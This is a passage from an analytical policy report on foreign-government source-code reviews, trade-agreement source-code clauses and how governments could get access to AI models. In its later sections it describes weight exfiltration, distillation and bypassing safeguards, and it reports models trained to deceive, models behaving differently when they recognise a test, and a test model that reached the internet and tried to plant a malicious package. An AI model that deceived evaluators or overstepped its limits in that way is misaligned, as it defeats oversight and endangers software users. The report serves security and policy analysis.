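Companies and governments have good reasons to keep these negotiations quiet, and many cases probably never became public. Symantec's refusal took more than a year to reach the press, and the lobbying over the FSB took about five months. A newspaper revealed IBM's concession, and Apple's refusal became public through testimony that helped the company in another dispute.

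The gaps in the evidence also differ by country. Russia's certification records list only reviews that took place, so they omit vendors that refused at the start or never applied. The Indian cases come mostly from public rules that trade associations openly opposed. A vendor that quietly gave its code to an Indian or Chinese ministry would have had no reason to announce it, nor would a ministry that dropped a request.

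For this reason the table is not enough to estimate p. India retreated on three of the four demands, or 75%, close to the 80% that would make joint refusal worthwhile in the illustration. But two of those retreats may stem from the same June 2025 memorandum, and counting them as one gives two out of three. Neither figure includes private requests, where a vendor has no allies and the government can give way or insist without anyone noticing.

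## How home governments and trade agreements responded

A home government that objects to foreign source-code reviews can put pressure on its own suppliers or persuade other governments to stop asking for them. The United States has tried both. In 2018 Congress ordered Pentagon suppliers to disclose which reviews they had allowed. Around the same time, negotiators in America, Europe and Asia were writing clauses into trade agreements that forbid governments to demand source code as a condition of sale. The defence law is aimed at vulnerabilities, while the trade clauses mainly protect trade secrets and leave governments considerable freedom to demand code for their own security.

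### Washington's reaction to ArcSight

Rob Joyce, the White House official who called foreign reviews "problematic" after the ArcSight story, was more concerned about intellectual property than security. According to Fortune, he said that if a company gave its code to China to enter the market, "you've got to wonder" whether competitors would start to adopt its features. Joyce had been a hacker at the National Security Agency and knew how useful source code is to an attacker, so his view of which risk was greater deserves some weight. But he was speaking at an event sponsored by HPE, which had allowed the ArcSight review.

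In reply to questions from Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the Pentagon admitted that source-code reviews might help Russia and China find vulnerabilities. Shaheen then backed a disclosure requirement in the defence authorisation bill for 2019, arguing that agencies had to know about "foreign source code exposure and other risky business practices", according to The Washington Times (2018).

The Senate's armed services committee approved its version of the bill by 25 votes to 2, ExecutiveGov reported, and the full Senate passed the final bill by 87 to 10, according to Gizmodo. These votes are poor evidence of support for the disclosure requirement, because the bill authorised the whole $716 billion defence budget. Lawyers for contractors objected from the start. In *Senate Armed Services Committee Proposes Expansive but Unclear Software Review Provisions* (2018), Covington complained that the draft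 did not define an "obligation" to a foreign party. This left unclear, for example, whether a company would have to report showing a foreign customer the changes it had made to fit a product to that customer's systems.

### What section 1655 requires

The requirement became section 1655 of the act, which the president signed on 13 August 2018. It forbids the Pentagon to use newly bought information technology, cybersecurity products, industrial control systems or weapon systems unless the supplier makes certain disclosures. Wiley Rein's *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA* (2018) summarises them. A supplier must reveal:

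- whether it has let any foreign government review code developed specially for the Pentagon, or has to allow such a review
- whether it has let certain governments review the source code of any product that the Pentagon uses or intends to use, or has to allow such a review
- whether it holds or has sought an export licence for products containing code custom-developed for the Pentagon

The act told the Pentagon to list the countries that threaten the cybersecurity of American defence systems, and the second item refers to the governments on that list. Congress was therefore concerned about any foreign reader of the Pentagon's own software, but mainly about adversaries when it came to ordinary commercial products.

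The act's disclosure requirement goes back five years, to August 2013. It would cover the reviews of three of the four products that Reuters named in January 2018: ArcSight, SAP's HANA and McAfee's network monitor. It would not cover the 2012 review of the fourth, Symantec's antivirus, even though the Pentagon used that software.

If the defence secretary decides that a disclosure reveals a risk to national security, he must act to reduce it and may attach conditions to the contract. The Pentagon must keep a register of disclosures for other agencies to consult when they buy software. Section 1655 doesn't forbid foreign reviews. Congress evidently expected them to continue and wanted them done more safely, because it told the Pentagon to develop a standard for third-party testing that vendors of commercial products could use "when dealing with foreign governments".

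In the earlier bargaining illustration, the act makes complying with a host government less attractive, but only for vendors that also sell to the Pentagon. It has one advantage over the sanctions on the FSB, which bound American companies but left Samsung free to comply. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that the Pentagon's proposed rule does not distinguish between American and foreign suppliers, so a German company such as SAP would face the same duty.

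### The rule of November 2024

The disclosure duty has had little practical effect because the Pentagon has been slow to write the rules for it. In November 2018 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018) asked for clarity because several businesses were already negotiating deals with foreign parties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule Requiring Disclosure* (2024), work stalled from May 2019 until mid-2024 over unspecified "technical issues". The Pentagon published a proposed rule on 15 November 2024.

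The text in the Federal Register (2024) goes well beyond the act. Suppliers would have to report any review by "a foreign person or foreign government", and the operative clauses do not mention the list of risky countries. Suppliers and their subcontractors would have to complete their disclosures before winning a contract and keep them up to date afterwards. Only open-source software would be exempt.

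Five trade associations objected in SIIA's *Multi-association comments regarding DFARS Case 2018–D064 Disclosure of Information Regarding Foreign Obligations* (2025). Their best point concerned the term "foreign person". Software companies in America employ many foreign citizens, who read their colleagues' code every day. If each reading counted as a review, companies would have to report almost every product they sell, and a Russian laboratory's visit would be one entry among thousands of harmless ones. Wheeler (2025), in *DFARS Case 2018-D064*, also found the scope confusing and "remarkably" broad.

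The associations were also right about missing records. Few companies can say which code they have shown to whom since 2013, or whether the Pentagon now uses a product that contains it. A wrong answer could expose them to a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get paid. The Pentagon expected 12,441 bidders to be affected and allowed an average of half an hour for each response, which is enough time to fill in a form but not to search more than a decade of records.

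Their objection to including commercial products is much weaker. American procurement law exempts commercial products from requirements like this one unless officials decide otherwise in writing. The Pentagon said it intended to make that decision because an exemption would exclude contracts Congress meant to cover. Crowell & Moring argued that the act clearly covers only noncommercial items. But section 1655, as SIIA quotes it, also applies to any product "that the Department is using or intends to use". ArcSight and HANA were commercial products, so a rule that exempted such products would miss the cases that led Congress to act.

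The associations asked for two further changes that would have the same effect. They wanted the five-year period to start from the date of the new contract clause, which would exclude the reviews of 2015 and 2016. They also wanted to exempt minor disclosures "under restricted access conditions", an idea endorsed by the members of Congress who settled the final bill. They proposed eight criteria, any one of which would be enough for the exemption. One was that the review took place at a facility controlled by the vendor, which HPE says was true of the ArcSight review. Another was that reviewers saw less than 2% of the code. In a product with a million lines, that could be nearly 20,000 lines, and the backdoor that someone tried to insert into Linux was only two lines long.

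The proposed rule also has a gap that its critics did not mention. It requires suppliers to say whether they themselves have allowed a review. Read literally, it would let Micro Focus, which bought ArcSight after the Russian review, answer that it had allowed none, even if the code had not changed.

As of early December 2026, no final rule appears to have been issued. The Pentagon has been rewriting its purchasing rules under an order to keep only provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound procurement. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, which replaced a version from December 2025, restricts equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but its subpart on security prohibitions does not require disclosure of source-code reviews. Section 1655 remains law, so the Pentagon may still write a final rule, though the order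 gives it a reason to drop the parts that go beyond the act.

### What the trade clauses forbid

The best-known model for a treaty clause on source code is Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The United States signed the agreement in 2016 and withdrew in 2017, but the other 11 members kept the clause in their successor agreement. The clause bars members from requiring the transfer of, or access to, source code owned by a person of another member as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of the software. Reading code in a clean room counts as access, so a government cannot avoid the clause by promising not to copy the code.

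Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, adds protection for algorithms. The European Union has written its own versions into agreements with Japan, the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

| Agreement | What governments may not do | What regulators and courts may still do | What else falls outside the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific, in force 2018 | Demand source code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Order changes to code; demand code in patent matters | Government procurement, critical infrastructure, software that is not mass-market |
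| USMCA, 2020 | The same, and demand algorithms expressed in the code | Demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Government procurement |
| EU–Japan, 2019 | Demand source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Demand code to remedy breaches of competition law or enforce intellectual property | Voluntary access, for instance in procurement |
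| EU–UK, 2021 | The same as EU–Japan | Demand code in court cases, competition cases and to protect the safety of users online | Voluntary access, for instance in procurement |
| EU–New Zealand, 2024 | Demand source code as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Examine code before or after sale to check that it complies with the law, including rules against bias | Voluntary access, for instance in procurement |

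All five agreements also have security exceptions. Those in the Trans-Pacific agreement and the USMCA allow each government to take any measure it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exceptions in the European agreements are narrower and refer to matters such as arms supplies and international emergencies.

These exceptions suggest that the negotiators were more concerned about protectionism and forced technology transfer than about spying. If they had believed that foreign reviewers were collecting vulnerabilities, they probably would not have let governments demand code on security grounds, the reason Russia, China and India all gave. The USMCA has a footnote protecting the code's status as a trade secret after a regulator has seen it, but it has no provision on what a regulator may do with a flaw.

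The clauses would therefore have stopped few of the demands in the earlier cases, even if the governments concerned had signed them. Russia could have relied on the exclusion for procurement, since vendors needed FSTEC's certificates to sell to the public sector. India's 2010 telecom rules concerned critical infrastructure, which the Trans-Pacific clause excludes. India's camera rules come closest to what the clauses forbid, because they cover ordinary products sold to anyone, though India would presumably cite security there too.

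The governments that ask for source code most often have also stayed out of the main agreements. Russia belongs to none of the five. China applied to join the Trans-Pacific agreement in 2021 but is not a member. It did join the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement, but that lists source code only as a topic for discussion. India is a partial exception. Its trade agreement with the United Kingdom, signed in July 2025, contains a source-code clause, although India was demanding code from camera makers that year.

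### The American reversal of October 2023

For several years the United States wanted a similar clause in the e-commerce agreement that about 90 members of the World Trade Organization were negotiating. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for the clause and for rules on the free flow of data. The office of US Trade Representative Katherine Tai explained that many countries were still examining their approach to data and source code, and that trade rules should not preempt those debates. The text negotiators settled in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

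Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, called the withdrawal a win for China. Business groups argued that the clause protects companies from having to give their most valuable secrets to foreign competitors, and thought its exceptions were enough for regulators with a legitimate reason to inspect source code. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics of the large technology companies welcomed the withdrawal because they feared the companies would use trade law to escape regulation at home.

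Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that source-code clauses could obstruct governments that want algorithms to be transparent, fair and accountable. The scope of the USMCA's exception depends largely on the word "specific". A regulator that suspects one company's recruitment software discriminates against women can open an investigation and demand the code. A law requiring every maker of recruitment software to submit its code before selling it would be much harder to fit into the exception, because the regulator would not yet suspect any particular company.

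The EU's agreement with New Zealand allows checks before sale and lets independent certification bodies see the code, which leaves room for the kind of access that the EU's AI Act gives regulators. The same wording would also suit a government that wanted source-code reviews like Russia's, because a test laboratory such as Echelon would probably count as a certification body. An exception wide enough for routine oversight of algorithms will probably also allow routine security reviews.

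The United States has since returned to seeking protection, this time in bilateral deals. The trade agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025 forbids Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over technology, production processes, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. This clause is much broader than the earlier ones, and the difference is important for AI.

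### Would the clauses cover an AI model?

Suppose a USMCA member required an American AI developer to hand over its model weights, the numbers learned in training, before selling the model there. No trade panel appears to have ruled on a source-code clause, so a panel would have to judge from the wording whether the USMCA's clause prohibits this. Under the usual rules of treaty interpretation, it would start with the ordinary meaning of the terms in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

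The USMCA does not define "source code", which ordinarily means instructions that people write in a programming language. Model weights do not fit that meaning, because nobody writes them and they are not instructions. The programs that a developer uses to train and run a model are source code, so the agreement's source-code clause covers a demand for those programs.

The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or ...". A trained model arguably fits this definition, because once the weights are fixed, the computer performs a definite series of multiplications and additions. But the source-code clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", which weakens the argument that it covers weights.

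A much simpler program shows why. Imagine that a bank scores loan applicants with this line:

`score = a * income - b * debt`

A computer works out the values of `a` and `b` from past loans, and the program reads them from a separate file. The source code expresses the steps (multiply, multiply again and subtract) but not the values. A government that demanded only the file would learn how heavily the bank counts debt, which is perhaps the most valuable thing about the program, without asking for source code or an algorithm expressed in it. A large AI model works the same way, but its file contains billions of numbers or more.

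The clause would cover the two values if a programmer had typed them into the line itself, but the better argument is probably that it does not cover them when they are stored elsewhere. The USMCA's investment chapter forbids governments to make an investment conditional on transferring "a particular technology, a production process, or other proprietary knowledge", so the negotiators knew how to write a broad phrase and chose a narrower one for software. Still, it seems odd that protection should depend on where a developer stores its numbers, and a panel might avoid that result by pointing to the clause's purpose of protecting valuable secrets.

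The investment chapter may give some protection, since model weights are very likely proprietary knowledge. But it protects only developers that invest in the host country, for example by building a data centre, and it restricts transfers without mentioning access without transfer. The Malaysian agreement has neither limit and would almost certainly cover weights.

The source-code clause also protects weights indirectly. To run a model, a government needs to know its architecture, meaning how its layers fit together and the order of its calculations. The developer's source code expresses that design, so the USMCA protects it as an algorithm. A government that could lawfully demand only the weights might receive a file of numbers it could not easily use, though skilled engineers could probably infer much of the architecture from how the file is organised.

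The clause does not cover a demand for API access, in which officials send the model inputs and study its outputs, because they see neither the source code nor the steps expressed in it. This makes the scholars' worry less serious for modern AI than for hand-written software. Regulators can test a model's behaviour, and perhaps even demand its weights, without seeing source code, though they would still need an exception to read the code that trained it.

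It is also unclear whether the words "import, distribution, sale or use" cover a model that runs on servers abroad and that customers reach over the internet, since no software crosses the border. The natural reading is that these customers still "use" the model in the host country, but a host government could argue that they are only buying a service.

The Pentagon's proposed rule has a similar gap. The text in the Federal Register defines source code as code in "a human-readable programming language", which excludes weights. Weights might qualify under the rule's broader term, "computer code", which covers instructions, rules or routines in a form that can make a computer perform an operation. But that term applies only to noncommercial products developed for the Pentagon. An AI developer that gave a foreign government the weights of a commercial model, but none of its source code, could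 probably sell the same model to the Pentagon without having to report the disclosure under this rule.

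## What changes when the thing requested is an AI model

An AI model consists of its weights and a fairly small program that runs them. A host government can test a model without seeing either, by sending it questions. A government that obtains the weights has a working copy of the product, which it can use for its own purposes if it has enough computers.

| | Source code of an ordinary product | AI model |
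|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | Instructions that a programmer can read | Answers to questions or, with deeper access, billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions |
| What the reviewer can learn | Flaws, backdoors and how features work | What the model can do, how to get round its safeguards and, from the training code, how to build a similar model |
| What the reviewer can carry away | A flaw, by remembering it | A trick for getting round safeguards or a training technique, by remembering it; the weights, only on a disk or over a network |
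| What assurance the review gives | Evidence about the code read, if it matches the binary | Evidence about the situations tested, if the tested model is the one in use |

### Four levels of access

API access is the mildest demand. A government can already test most commercial models this way as an ordinary customer, so it would probably ask the developer for access before release or for higher usage limits. The results can be hard to interpret because safeguards can hide what a model is capable of (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, testers do not know whether it could have.

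A developer can remove that doubt by offering a version without the training that makes it refuse and switching off the filters that screen questions and answers. Tests then come closer to showing the model's real limits. But officials who can test whether the model will plan a cyberattack can also use it to plan one. Charnock and colleagues raise this risk for any malicious evaluator.

Inspecting a model's internals goes further. Testers can look at activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and at gradients, which show how the result would change if each weight changed slightly. They may also train the model further on their own data to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. This access can reveal a good deal about the design, since even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can let outsiders work out its size and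 parts of its architecture. The developer can limit the risk by holding the tests on its premises or giving testers special tools through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers.

A government that has the weights can do all of this indefinitely and unobserved. It can also remove the safeguards and pass copies to other agencies. Copies can easily spread further. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer cannot update or recall leaked weights, whereas a software vendor whose code leaks can fix the flaws in it and send customers a new version. Leaked weights do lose value as better models appear.

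### The RUSI matrix

The most systematic attempt to rate these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It contains a matrix that sets eight kinds of access against eight kinds of risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert developed the matrix in three online workshops between October and December 2025 with people from AI companies, testing organisations, governments and the security industry, and drew on 39 experts in all. A rating of "high" means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, "medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

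These are some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High |
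| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because someone who has it can insert a backdoor or remove safety controls. They also found some risk in every other kind of access, including only asking the model questions and reading its answers. For example, someone can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with its models.

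The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google, which has a commercial interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The bigger limitation for this report is that the matrix covers independent testers and explicitly excludes government regulators. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also treats governments and independent testers as separate groups.

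Many of the precautions that Hurel and colleagues recommend are contractual, such as promises to destroy data and not use it for distillation. A testing company that broke such a promise could be sued and would lose its other clients. A developer has much less power to punish a state that breaks one, and Microsoft was in the same position when it licensed its source code to governments. The ratings for theft and harmful use should therefore probably be higher when the tester is a foreign government.

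The rating for changing internals may be too high for an AI model. Tampering endangers other customers only if the altered model is the one they use. A developer can give visitors a separate copy to experiment on and delete it afterwards, which removes most of that danger. For a developer facing a foreign government, losing the weights is probably a more serious risk.

### What visitors can carry away

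Visitors to a clean room can remember a software flaw, but nobody could memorise a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a visitor who wrote down one weight every second would need about 32,000 years to copy it. As long as nobody brings in a disk, a clean room therefore protects weights far better than it protected the code of a product like ArcSight.

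The developer also has to stop the file from leaving over a network. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. To make stealing a terabyte take a year, a developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 32,000 bytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, a second. That is enough for a team of inspectors but far too little for a commercial service with millions of users.

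A commercial service therefore needs other protection, because a thief who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a model would have produced a given answer. On a model with 30 billion weights, this check left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take at least 200 days instead of one.

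Other valuable parts of an AI system are small enough to remember. A visitor who finds a wording that gets round the safeguards can memorise it as easily as a software flaw. The same is true of many training techniques. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, warns that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak in a casual conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen technique can also improve every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

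A developer that opens its training code in a clean room may therefore give away more than one that lets visitors run tests on the weights. A host government used to traditional source-code reviews might well ask for the training code first, since that code looks most like what the government has inspected before.

### Guarding weights against states

RAND researchers have defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about level 3. Anthropic says its controls mainly target attackers who do not work for states, which supports that estimate. The newsletter also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos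 Preview. The group used the model, but the newsletter does not report that it stole the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for level 5, said in a talk, *Security*, that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops.

The draft of that standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes stronger protection, designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in isolated enclosures, each within a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how much data could leave, so that a thief who had defeated every other defence would still need an impractically long time to copy the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues hope to make this level achievable by 2028 or 2029, but are unsure whether private companies can vet their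 staff well enough without government help.

These plans would give foreign inspectors little access. Nobody could test such a model over the internet, and only people with the highest clearance could enter the secure area without an escort. A developer might be able to offer supervised visits or tests of a less sensitive model.

Handing over the weights would undo much of this work, because a thief would go after whichever holder had the weakest defences. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year (an invented figure). The yearly risk of theft is then 5% if only the developer holds the weights, almost 10% if one government also has a copy, and 43% if ten governments do. A developer that gives its weights to one government will also find it harder to refuse the next.

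### Why reviewers have to run tests

A programmer could work out what the attempted Linux backdoor did by reading it closely, but nobody can do that with the weights of a large model. Unlike the two stored values in the bank's loan program, a single weight has no plain meaning, because a behaviour usually depends on a vast number of weights, each of which also affects much else. A model might write sound software for everyone except users who mention a particular ministry, and no single weight would show this. The RUSI matrix cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained deceptive behaviour into models and found that it survived later safety training.

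Reviewing a model means running it. Suppose testers ask 10,000 questions typical of ordinary use and see no bad answers. If the model answered a share p of such questions badly, the chance of seeing no bad answers would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is below 5% when p exceeds about 0.03%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But on a service that answers 100 million questions a day, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 30,000 bad answers daily.

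Random testing is much weaker against a deliberate trigger. If the hidden behaviour appears only after five particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible sequences. Trying a million a second would take about three million years. Testers who can see the model's internals can look for signs of the behaviour without finding the exact words that trigger it. Charnock and colleagues think this makes backdoors easier to detect, but no test of this kind can prove that a model has none.

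A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas source code stays the same whoever inspects it. Charnock and colleagues note that the testing organisation Apollo Research was concerned that such recognition may have contributed to the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testing a model also carries risks that reading its code does not. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers have to get it to try, and if it succeeds, they have that help. A list of test questions about biological weapons also shows what a government knows and fears, so the government may not want to send the questions to a foreign company's servers.

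### Matching the tested model to the one in use

British inspectors spent years trying to establish binary equivalence for Huawei's equipment. This can be much easier or much harder for an AI model. If customers run the model on their own computers, they receive the weights as a finished file that doesn't need compiling, so an inspector can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the tested file. The program that runs the weights must still be checked for binary equivalence.

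Most customers of the leading developers, however, use a model on the developer's servers and receive only its answers. The developer can replace the weights overnight, or keep them and change the filters or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Most such changes are innocent, since developers constantly correct faults and cut costs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even in the few weeks between an outside test and the model's release.

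A government could repeat its tests on the public service from time to time, using accounts the developer doesn't recognise. Similar answers would be some evidence that the model was the same, but would not rule out a new hidden behaviour.

Rinberg and colleagues use a more exact method. A model chooses each word partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value, or seed. Anyone with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. A closely related method could detect from only 300 tokens, or word fragments, that a provider had substituted a compressed version of a model. But the checker needs a trusted copy of the weights, which the developer does not want to hand over.

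Zero-knowledge proofs would in principle avoid this problem, because they let a developer prove that it ran a certain calculation without revealing the weights. For models the size of Llama 2, now an old model, generating a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, proving a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours.

### Testing a model without holding it

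A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, is the most practical answer so far. It encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer should not be able to read it. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a regulator could use one to test a model without seeing it, while the operator of the hardware could not see the tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works:

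1. The developer and the tester agree on the software that will run in the enclave.
2. As the software loads, the chip calculates its fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that derives from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
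5. The enclave runs the tests, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues also let either side black out parts of its own code, as long as the hidden code uses only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.

In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute used an enclave to run a set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once the materials were in place. The trial showed that a company and a government could agree on a procedure, but it put no real secrets at risk, because the questions and the model, GPT-2 from 2019, were already public.

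Trask and colleagues went further in a pilot published in November 2026, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model whose weights are secret, with private questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own secret questions about harmful content in the local context. A government body thus tested a foreign company's model without receiving the weights or showing the company its questions. The published account gives no scores, so it is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

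The pilot had important limits. Google could not rebuild the model from open-source components in the time available, so the testers had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild parts of the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The protection relies on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user, and in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. A friendly government may accept this, but one that suspects Google of working with American intelligence probably would not, especially as the chipmakers, Intel and Nvidia, are also American.

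The model's size is another obstacle. The pilot used one Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of them working together under the same protection. Speed is a smaller problem, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and reviewing each other's code took more effort than the computing.

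The location of the enclave also matters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that chip designers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. The host country's engineers could try to extract the weights from a machine located there, and the developer's home government could try to extract the questions if the machine were in its country instead. A site in a third country that both sides trust might help, although neither pilot tried this.

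Enclaves can also help with matching. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a model in an enclave and lets anyone check which versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt the provider has approved. If a developer ran its public service this way, a government could check that customers were using the version it had tested. A one-off test in an enclave can't show this, and Beers and Toner left the question of how to stop developers switching models after an audit for future work.

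### The case against limited access

Critics argue that arrangements like these protect developers but don't allow a proper inspection. The best-known version of this argument is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues argue that testers who can only ask a model questions try a tiny share of the possible inputs, and that the testers' own assumptions influence which ones they choose. Without knowing how the model was built, testers may also misunderstand why it gave an answer. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals and information about its training.

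A short deadline can limit a review as much as restricted access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can find obvious problems but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones.

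*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least to test the system by asking it questions. This is less risky than studying the system's internals, and it shows how the system behaves in use, which a study of the internals may not. Both sides accept that some audits need more than questions and answers, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks.

How much access a host government needs depends on what it is worried about. If it wants to know whether a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, it can learn most of what it needs by asking the chatbot many questions. If it fears that a foreign developer has planted a hidden behaviour, Casper and colleagues are right that questions alone give weak assurance. That is a reason to inspect the model's internals, which the government can do without taking the weights away. Possessing the weights would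 let it examine them privately and for as long as it liked, but it still could not prove that nothing was hidden.

The best argument for possession is that a government without it has to trust the developer. If the government inspects the model's internals through the developer's tools, it has to believe that those tools report the real activations and that the developer has not substituted a model with fewer problems for the visit. In an enclave, the developer must also approve every test before it runs, so it can refuse inconvenient ones. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research, but a host government with that power could also require tests designed to extract secrets.

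Governments that cannot accept these limits can use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They can test it on their own machines for as long as they like, without revealing their questions or negotiating with anyone. They still have to run tests to look for hidden behaviour, and they may have to accept a less capable model.

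## How demands for access to AI models have gone so far

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was so good at hacking that it posed a global security threat, and limited access to the mainly American partners in Project Glasswing. The European Union began asking for access that spring and received it in September. Published accounts of the negotiation rely on spokespeople and anonymous officials, and they leave out the terms. But they are the best evidence of how a foreign government bargains for a frontier model.

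### Five months of asking for Mythos

The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested access, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received it. ENISA helps member states defend their networks and does not regulate AI developers. It hoped to join Project Glasswing.

At first the Commission could only ask for access, because its power to demand it under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not begin until 2 August. By mid-May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without success, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was already saying that once the new powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, IAPP reported.

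Anthropic and the White House both contributed to the delay. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was good at finding flaws and could be misused, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. In April the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power, but an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have admitted ENISA sooner if the White House had not objected.

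Commission officials flew to San Francisco in the last week of May, and that weekend Anthropic told them that ENISA could have access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Dubois and Murgia's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (2026) reported that this was the first such offer outside the United States and Britain.

The EU had to set up a secure way of using the model before it could accept, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. This was a sensible precaution with a model built to break into computers. In September, Anthropic disclosed that a badly configured test had let Mythos 5, the preview's successor, reach the open internet and try to plant a malicious package in a public software library.

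The two sides also had to agree how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used Mythos, heise reported. Negotiations over source code had mostly concerned what the inspecting government might learn about the vendor. But an agency that uses a model on the developer's servers sends the developer its questions, and perhaps the code of the networks it is trying to protect. With Fable 5, the version of Mythos it released to the public in June, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

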